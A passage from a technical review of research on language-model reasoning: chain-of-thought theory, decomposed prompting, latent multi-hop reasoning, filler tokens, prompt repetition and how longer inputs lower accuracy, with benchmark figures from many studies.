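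Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a path connects two nodes in a directed graph |
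| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer that writes t intermediate steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A Turing machine can reproduce anything that transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

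The limits in the first two rows depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the cup problem. The positive results assume an idealised transformer, in which each attention head (the part that reads from earlier positions) spreads its attention equally over the positions it selects and ignores the rest. They also require small changes to how the layers normalise their inputs and to which positions each token can read. The numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

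In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead assumed that each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length n. In their setting, a transformer that writes only about log n steps is still limited to problems in AC⁰, a weaker relative of TC⁰, just as it is in a single pass.

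They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, needed very little depth. Composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits needed either a very deep network or a written chain. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly reports that written steps helped only on tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps allowed lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

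The positive theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The chains in the proofs also look nothing like an explanation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how the proofs typically use the written tokens to record the state and memory of a simulated machine.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer's chain is replaced with something unrelated to its content, the transformer can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit, regardless of how it was trained. The paper confirms this with small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible outcomes. Those that wrote the running result solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the chain was erased before they answered.

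Erasing the reasoning chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. However, when He et al. kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Some of the drop from erasing the chain may therefore come from deleting a finished answer rather than the intermediate results that led to it.

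None of these theorems rules out answering the *Salt Road* question in one pass. The question takes two look-ups however long the passage is, and a network with dozens of layers has enough depth for both. If a model fails, it probably hasn't learned something it needed. The theory applies more directly to open-ended searches, such as checking whether any path connects two entities in a knowledge graph. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof about this search for one idealised type of transformer. Even in a graph without loops, the number of steps required is at least proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of entities, so two or three triples would be far too few.

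### The compositionality gap and the methods that followed

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts separately. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 70 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 30%. According to Balesni and colleagues, Press's team found a significant gap in several models. This made decomposition look like an obvious remedy.

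Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, in which the model writes follow-up questions, like the two *Salt Road* sub-questions, and answers them within a single reply. The model chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and the original question stays in its context.

Least-to-most prompting, by Denny Zhou and colleagues, separates planning from answering. One prompt has the model list sub-questions from easiest to hardest. A second prompt has it answer them in order, ending with the original question. Because the plan is made first, the model can't revise it based on what it finds while answering.

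*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) structures decomposition more like software. A "decomposer" prompt writes one sub-question and names the handler that should answer it. A control program sends the sub-question to that handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's context and prompts it for the next one, until the decomposer writes an end marker. A handler can be another prompt with its own worked examples, ordinary code or a search engine, and it can also call the decomposer again. GPT-3 had trouble finding a letter by its position in a word, such as the fourth, so one handler split that job into listing the letters with their positions and then picking one.

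One comparison by Khot and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of separate prompts. The task was to join the letters at a given position in several words. They compared Decomposed Prompting, which splits the work across separate prompts, with a single chain-of-thought that wrote out the same steps. Decomposed Prompting did better, so the content of the steps can't explain the whole advantage. Separate prompts can include more examples of each small skill, and each call has less text to process. The comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

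Another of their results shows how easily a modular system can gain accuracy for reasons unrelated to decomposition. On two sets of maths problems, adding a handler that corrected formatting mistakes in ordinary chain-of-thought answers raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points, without splitting up the problems.

### Two and three look-ups without written steps

Measuring whether a model can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step is difficult. A model that answers "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" may have read the film's title and the city in the same article, so it may not need the director's name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

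Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional married people whose spouses were born in fictional cities. Training included the separate facts about everyone, but two-hop questions about only 450 of them. On two-hop questions about the other 243, the models did well when they wrote the spouse's name first but no better than chance when they answered directly.

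Two variations produced a different result. When the facts appeared together in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine them without writing an intermediate step. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, compared with about 65% when the question named the language directly. The total failure on invented pairs may therefore reflect fine-tuning more than a general limit of transformers.

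Newer models can answer more multi-hop questions without writing out the intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% and 18%, or 60% and 34% with content-free filler tokens before the answer. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, so Greenblatt forced the start of each reply to prevent it. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning still seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

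Writing out steps still helped greatly in these tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, it correctly answered 99.7% of the questions about individual facts and 96.8% of the combined questions. Without written steps, it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which correctly answered 17% of two-hop questions, or 31% with filler.

Accuracy depends heavily on whether a model must recall the facts or can read them in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) on chains of Wikidata facts with reasoning switched off. The models either had to recall facts they had already shown they knew, or were given the facts in the prompt with invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. With two facts, they answered 37% to 64% of questions correctly from memory and 100% from the prompt. With three facts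 in the prompt, they still answered at least 94% correctly. Longer chains in the prompt were harder, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 81% at four facts to 29% at six.

This matters for most experiments with triples, because they put the evidence in the prompt. If a current model can already combine two stated facts every time, writing down the bridge entity can't improve its answer to a question like the one about *The Salt Road*. Doing so may still help if the chain is longer, if the model has to recall a fact, or if the passage is harder to read than a list of simple statements.

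Searching a graph is harder than following named relations. Detkov and colleagues also gave the same three models a list of the links in a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes and asked for a node exactly two links from a starting point. The models succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time, although they could name a direct neighbour almost perfectly. Part of the difficulty is that they had to rule out every node with a shorter route, which isn't necessary when answering a question about a director's birthplace.

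Small models may be unable to combine even simple stated facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last is a question about a birth year. Most models stayed near the guessing rate of 33.3%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and the best reached only about 50%. The compositionality gap therefore depends on the model and the kind of fact, and its size in 2022 is a poor guide to how much decomposition can help now.

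### One correct plan, used in two ways

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, measured what decomposition adds when the plan is correct. They tested nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,433 questions from six benchmarks (Bamboogle, Mintaka, HotpotQA, CRAG, FRAMES and MuSiQue). The models had to answer from memory, without documents or search.

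Each question came with a plan that decomposed it into steps, written in a small programming-like language. For example, the plan for "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" is to find the founding members, then the capital of each, and then the northernmost of those capitals. If a benchmark already included annotated steps, a language model translated them into this language. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plan. Madhwal and colleagues then checked every plan by hand, so that bad planning couldn't explain a wrong answer.

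They compared three ways of answering. In direct prompting, the model receives the question and must give a one-line answer. In assistive prompting, it receives the complete plan and fills in all the intermediate answers in a single reply. In incremental prompting, a program sends each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in, and a last call uses the resulting chain to answer the original question. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each final answer matched the reference.

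These are the results for five of the models on two of the benchmarks. The columns for assistive and incremental prompting show the change from direct prompting in percentage points.

| Model | Bamboogle: direct (%) | Assistive | Incremental | MuSiQue: direct (%) | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.6 | +20.2 | +21.0 | 12.8 | +7.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
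| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5 | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9 | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 |

With the assistive plan, Qwen2.5-72B answered 33 more of Bamboogle's 123 questions correctly, a gain of 26.8 points. GPT-5.1 answered only one more of MuSiQue's 282 questions correctly with the plan, a gain of 0.4 points, and 22 fewer when the sub-questions were sent separately.

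But this contrast changes the benchmark as well as the model. Qwen gained only 2.8 points on MuSiQue, and GPT-5.1 gained 3.2 on Bamboogle, though it had much less room to improve. The equally weighted average over all six benchmarks is a fairer comparison. On that measure, assistive prompting raised Qwen's accuracy by 11 points and GPT-5.1's by 0.3. Incremental prompting raised Qwen's by 12 and lowered GPT-5.1's by almost 4. The difference between weaker and stronger models is therefore real, but smaller than in the most extreme pair.

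Qwen probably gained little on MuSiQue because it lacked the necessary knowledge. A plan can include a step for identifying a film's director before looking for a birthplace, but it doesn't supply the director's name. For GPT-5.1, Madhwal and colleagues examined the questions on which the direct and assistive answers disagreed. The plan corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% of these cases and made a right answer wrong in 17.6%. In the other 67.1%, both answers were wrong. Such disagreements can still help flag unreliable answers.

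Not all of these errors are gaps in knowledge. One question is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab, the name of both an Indian state and a Pakistani province. With the plan, GPT-5.1 gave the area of Lahore, in Pakistan, as 1,772 km². The reference answer is 310 km², apparently for Ludhiana, in India. The plan couldn't help because it kept the question's ambiguity.

### Is it the plan that helps?

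The plans in Madhwal and colleagues' prompts contain no facts about the answer, but they add an interpretation of the question that a person has checked, including the type of answer each step should produce. Madhwal and colleagues nonetheless describe the prompts as changing only how the model reasons, without adding facts or supervision. A system without such plans would have to write its own. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them, 103 of 120 plans passed a manual check.

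The assistive prompt also differs from the direct one in ways unrelated to the plan. It includes a few worked examples from the same benchmark, while the direct prompt contains only instructions. It also makes the model write every intermediate answer, while the direct prompt allows one line. Both the input and the output are longer, so the comparison doesn't control for length.

The incremental results help separate some of these differences, because Madhwal and colleagues mention worked examples only for the assistive prompt. Qwen2.5-72B gained slightly more on Bamboogle from incremental prompting than from assistive prompting, so the examples are unlikely to explain most of its improvement. But Mistral 7B gained 7.5 points on MuSiQue with the assistive prompt and only 0.7 with the incremental one. The examples could account for much of that difference, as could having the whole plan available.

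Comparing these two prompts doesn't separate the benefit of the plan from the benefit of writing steps, because the comparison leaves out ordinary chain-of-thought. If Qwen had been told only to reason before answering, it might well have written the bridge entity without being given the sub-questions. A fairer control would provide equally long examples and the same room for intermediate answers, but no plan for the question at hand. Any gain over this control could then be attributed to the plan.

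Madhwal and colleagues suggest that decomposition stops helping the strongest models because these models have internalised the necessary chains of reasoning. But they ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to medium, so it could write out the steps before its one-line answer. Across all nine models, direct replies averaged 199 output tokens, far more than one line needs, which suggests that some models did reason at length even when asked for a direct answer. For those models, the study compares a supplied plan with the model's own, so it shows little about whether they need written steps.

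### How separate steps lose context and pass on errors

Incremental prompting may have hurt the strongest models because each call includes so little context. The sub-question "Where was Ana Petri born?" doesn't mention a film, so if a tennis player has the same name, the model can't tell which person the question is about. Madhwal and colleagues also asked for answers of one to three words where possible, which leaves little room for doubts or alternatives. In the last call, the model has only the chain to work from, even if the original question would have revealed a mistake.

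Longer chains also have more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of two steps is right 81% of the time and a chain of four only 66%. *Reasoning about Reasoning* describes work with a similar model of accumulating errors, in which accuracy first rises with the length of the chain and then falls. Real errors may reduce accuracy less than this if a model can go back and correct them, but it cannot do so when a program passes on only a short answer.

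Errors can also spread when the whole plan is in the model's context. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the artist behind the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. When it answered directly, it correctly gave 5 August 1948. With the assistive plan, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, and then gave Parkinson's birth date.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the direct answer comes from a shortcut, and that the model lacks the intermediate fact. That seems doubtful here, because a model is unlikely to get a full date right by luck. It probably associated the book with Elmore, or identified the artist in its own reasoning before answering. Having to give a name first may have produced a worse guess, which then determined the rest of the chain. A written intermediate result makes the next look-up easier, whether or not that result is correct.

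### Comparing methods at the same cost

Splitting a question into parts uses tokens that the model could have used for a longer chain-of-thought or for several attempts followed by a vote. Theory suggests that these options are not equivalent for serial problems. He et al. proved that running a transformer any fixed number of times is equivalent to a fixed-depth circuit. With many cup shuffles, a vote among a hundred immediate answers would therefore be little better than one guess, while a single running record of similar total length could solve the problem. The same limit applies to decomposition if the number of sub-questions is fixed and each answer is short.

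For questions about facts, no such theorem shows that writing intermediate steps works better than drawing more samples. In the Chain-of-Knowledge experiments, sampling ten ordinary reasoning chains did slightly better on CommonsenseQA than using triples with verification, though the two methods used different amounts of computation. In their letter task, Khot and colleagues compared methods that used the same steps, but did not match the number of model calls or examples.

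Madhwal and colleagues measured token use, but for detecting wrong answers rather than for accuracy. Getting both a direct and an assistive answer and comparing them took 4,702 tokens per question on average, 5.6 times as many as a direct answer alone. Self-consistency, with seven sampled answers, took 5,420. These totals are close enough to make a comparison of accuracy worthwhile, but the result could depend on whether input tokens are counted. Input made up 4,197 of the 4,702 tokens, mostly instructions, examples and plans. Self-consistency would have to use 13% fewer tokens to match the total, or 38% fewer output tokens to match only what the models wrote.

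## Extra tokens that carry no information

Some of the benefit of a written step may come from the extra tokens rather than their content. Suppose forty dots, which name neither the director nor her birthplace, replace the two triples before the model answers the *Salt Road* question. In tests, meaningless text like this mostly didn't help models released up to 2023, but several later models get more answers right when it comes before the answer.

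### How a dot can help

A transformer runs a dot through all of its layers, just as it does a name. At the dot's position, the model can attend to the question and the passage, and later positions can use what it computed there. Forty dots between the question and the answer therefore give the model forty more positions at which to work on the question. It might retrieve the film's director at one and rule out the composer at another, then use both results at the position that produces the answer. Dots before the question can't help in this way because a position can't attend to later ones.

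Filler dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. What the model computes at a dot is available to later positions only in the layers above, so the number of layers still limits the number of sequential steps. If the model writes out an intermediate result, such as a name, that result becomes input to the first layer, and later steps can use every layer to build on it.

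Theorists call such tokens padding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Padding can't take them beyond TC⁰ because a fixed-depth circuit whose size is polynomial in the input length n can simulate the transformer. Adding n² or n³ padding tokens makes the circuit larger, but its size is still polynomial and its depth is the same. The new part of the result is that transformers with padding can solve every problem in TC⁰.

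*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) obtains the same class for transformers with pause tokens when their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. When precision is fixed, transformers with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in the smaller class AC⁰, while those without pause tokens can solve only some of these problems.

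Padding can't supply the extra rounds of computation needed to track cups through a long series of shuffles. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 128 shuffles take seven rounds and 256 take eight. With enough shuffles, the number of rounds exceeds any fixed number of layers, and no known method avoids this. Running the same layers repeatedly does add rounds, so *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and looping as extra depth.

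### Training a model to use dots

Early experiments found no benefit from filler tokens. In tests by Wei and colleagues, LaMDA scored about the same on GSM8K with dots as without them. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues and, separately, Kshitij Sachan tried filler on commercial models. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

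Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers could use dots at all by training a small Llama model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

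The puzzle suits dots because the work splits into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings and, in the next layer, look for a third string that cancels the sum. With 12 strings of three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them, despite training for five times as many steps without dots.

The model learned this only from a mix of training examples, half containing dots and half containing written sums for the pairs in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, using 14 strings, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as for immediate answers. When each step in the written examples depended on the one before, as in most human reasoning, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though later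 ones might if ordinary text contained enough reasoning with steps that can be done in parallel.

Developers can also train a model with a special pause token. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Sachin Goyal and colleagues improved results on several benchmarks by including pause tokens from pretraining onwards, but got mixed results when they introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning.

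### Filler and competition problems

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many recent models benefit from filler without special training. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school competitions. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them without reasoning, regardless of how hard the problems were, which suggests that it had memorised answers.

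The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply immediately with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so the model could not write out any reasoning first. In the main filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem.

With this filler, Opus 4.5 rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, a net gain of about 53 problems. Counting only to 30 gave 49.0%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. The kind of filler made little difference. The model scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. With 12,000 tokens for actual reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems, a gain about eight times as large as the gain from filler.

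Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem until it appeared five times. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Problem once | With counting to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
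| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

The changes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are small enough to be noise, which fits the earlier null results. Qwen gained from repeats, but its gain from counting could be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the oldest model with a measurable gain from repeats, so the ability had gone unnoticed for some time.

A reader of the post proposed another explanation. The prompt described the filler as giving the model "extra space to process the problem", and this description might itself have improved the answers, as small changes in wording sometimes do. Greenblatt reran Opus 4.5 with the description changed:

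| What the prompt contained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1 |
| The description of extra space, but no filler | 45.8 |

The gain depended on the tokens and hardly at all on the description. Greenblatt points out that the whole gain could come from better arithmetic. On generated arithmetic expressions, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. Questions about a director's birthplace involve no arithmetic, so a gain of this size may not carry over to them. But filler also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop factual questions in Greenblatt's later tests, so it may help with look-ups too.

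### Why a repeated prompt is different from filler

When a prompt contains a passage followed by a question, the model processes the passage without access to the question. Repeating both adds no facts, but every position in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so the model processes the passage again with the question available.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested whether repeating the whole prompt improves accuracy in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

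The largest gains came on tasks where the order of the text matters. In one, the model read a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3% to 97.3%, presumably because it already knew which name to look for when counting through the second copy. For multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the options came before the question.

Leviathan and colleagues also tested a control in which they padded the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated prompt. This didn't improve accuracy. The result seems to conflict with Greenblatt's, although two of the seven models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, showed no clear gain from filler in Greenblatt's tests either. The control shows that repetition did more than lengthen the prompt for those seven models, but it doesn't rule out that filler helps newer ones.

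Repeating the prompt lost most of its benefit when the models were asked to think step by step. It significantly improved results in five of 28 tests and worsened them in one. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway.

Which part of the prompt is repeated also seems to matter. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question on HotpotQA and two other question-answering datasets, and accuracy did not change. A second copy of the question doesn't make the model process the passage again, which may be why it didn't help.

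If a model copies the triple (The Salt Road, directed by, Ana Petri) from the passage after reading the question, it processes part of the evidence a second time with the question available. Repeating the original sentence might help just as much.

### Filler in smaller models

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested filler in open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes or padding symbols. Filler worked best directly before the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt. On maths problems, accuracy fell sharply when the filler came after that word, probably because the models tended to continue the filler instead of answering.

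The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most. Its accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 42.7% to 53.0% with 64 spaces. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.6% to 81.1% with 128 spaces, while Qwen2.5-32B never gained more than 0.2 points. Some models got worse. Gemma 3 4B fell from 60.0% on MMLU without filler to between 57.0% and 57.8% with 16 to 256 spaces. Very long filler did much more damage. With 2,048 spaces, Llama's accuracy on ARC fell to 25.7%, about the same as guessing.

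Jang and colleagues argue that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's results, in which the weakest models gained little or nothing. The scoring may explain the difference. Jang and colleagues counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so if a model is biased toward one letter, filler could raise its score just by weakening that bias. The largest gains are also the best of many combinations of symbol and length, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

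### What the model computes at the dots

In July 2026, Brauer and colleagues studied what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler positions. Filler helped both models on all four kinds of task tested. The largest gains were on chains of simple equations, where DeepSeek rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi from 18% to 36%. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, on these equations when its reasoning was suppressed, raising its score from 31% to 46%.

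One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Brauer and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which token each would produce if the computation stopped there. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

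To test whether the model uses these values, they took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They then replaced what DeepSeek had computed at the dots for one question with what it had computed for the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that the dots hold intermediate results that affect the answer.

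They also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This matches the theoretical distinction that dots give a model more room to compute while written reasoning gives it more steps, although the comparison covers only one task and one model.

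Some gains from filler arise differently. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplication problems without worked examples. With counting as filler, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have worked on the problem at those positions, so this small gain must have another cause, such as a change in how the answer position distributes its attention.

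Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with ten worked examples, and the effect depended heavily on the model and the task. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic expressions. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on the expressions. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the expressions, but this figure is unreliable. The model's interface doesn't let researchers write the start of the reply, and the model often reasoned openly despite the instructions. Discarding those replies probably left an easier set of problems.

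Filler can also greatly reduce accuracy. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced very long replies instead of short answers.

### Using filler as a control

When a recent model has its reasoning switched off, the extra tokens in triples may by themselves raise its accuracy by several points. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on Greenblatt's problems, so triples that produced the same gain would have done no better than counting.

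A test of a structured method therefore needs at least two controls besides an immediate answer. One replaces the triples with about the same number of filler tokens, to measure the effect of extra positions. The other repeats the question, or both the passage and the question, to measure the effect of a second reading. In the *Salt Road* example, a second copy of the passage contains both facts about Ana Petri, so if triples produce better results, they must do more than repeat those facts. They might help by leaving out the composer or by putting the two facts in a useful order.

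The placement and type of filler, and whether the worked examples include it, can change the result of the filler condition. The filler has to come after the question, as the triples do. When Baherwani and colleagues placed it before the question, Opus 4.5's gain on multiplication shrank from 8.9 points to 1.6. The worked examples should also contain filler. In one set of Qwen3-235B tests, 13 of 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy without worked examples, but all 17 raised it when ten examples showed the same pattern. A single kind of filler may happen to suit a model or disrupt it, so researchers should try several kinds and report how many replies break the required format.

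Models usually write triples themselves, whereas filler tokens normally come in the prompt. This difference seems to matter little for accuracy. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" in the prompt, and 82.0% when the model wrote the repeated word itself. But two conditions with equal token counts can take very different amounts of time, because a model can process supplied tokens in parallel but has to write its own one at a time.

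Chain-of-Knowledge's small gains with GPT-3.5 Turbo probably didn't come from the extra tokens alone, because GPT-3.5 didn't benefit from filler tokens in Greenblatt's tests. The gains also can't have come from rereading the evidence, since the model wrote the triples from memory. Both explanations are more plausible for newer models that copy triples from a passage, especially when they can't reason in writing first.

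## The cost of longer inputs and the benefit of leaving text out

Filler can help a recent model, but longer inputs often lower accuracy. Triples that replace a long passage may therefore help mainly by shortening the input.

### Distractors, position and distance

Extra text does the most harm when it looks relevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unneeded text to the questions in 11 benchmarks. Adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 87.3% to 85.0%, while adding a passage that a language model had written to resemble relevant material lowered it to 37.4%. Graz, the composer's birthplace, is this kind of distractor. A filter removed passages that helped with the answer, but it could have let through passages that contradicted the real evidence, so some of the drop may come from conflicting facts.

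Where the evidence appears in the input also matters. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information best near the beginning or end of a long input and worst in the middle. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to multi-hop questions, with 20 documents in each prompt. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.2% when the two necessary documents came first, 41.2% when they were 10th and 11th, and 52.7% when they came last. Moving the second document from 11th to 15th place lowered the score from 41.2% to 38.2%. The distance between the documents seems to matter too, although moving a document also changes its position.

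These models date from 2023, and newer ones can be much better at finding a single fact. In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found individual drug measurements among up to 7,000 with 99% to 100% accuracy, and its accuracy didn't drop for facts in the middle of the input. Every fact had the same sentence form and a unique combination of names, which probably made the right one easier to find than a relevant paragraph in ordinary prose.

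### Length without distraction

A model may find the evidence in a long input and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by lengthening short problems. They put the evidence first and the question last, with thousands of tokens from Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and the short programming tasks in HumanEval. A fourth task was to add up three of 50 listed variables.

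A separate prompt tested retrieval by having the model copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Du and colleagues then varied what came between the evidence and the question. They replaced the essays with spaces, which contain nothing to distract the model. They also masked the extra tokens, so that the model couldn't attend to them at all and the only change was a greater distance between evidence and question. In a further condition, they put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence right next to the question. These are the changes in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 extra tokens:

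| Task | Short prompt (%) | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked tokens between | Spaces first, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

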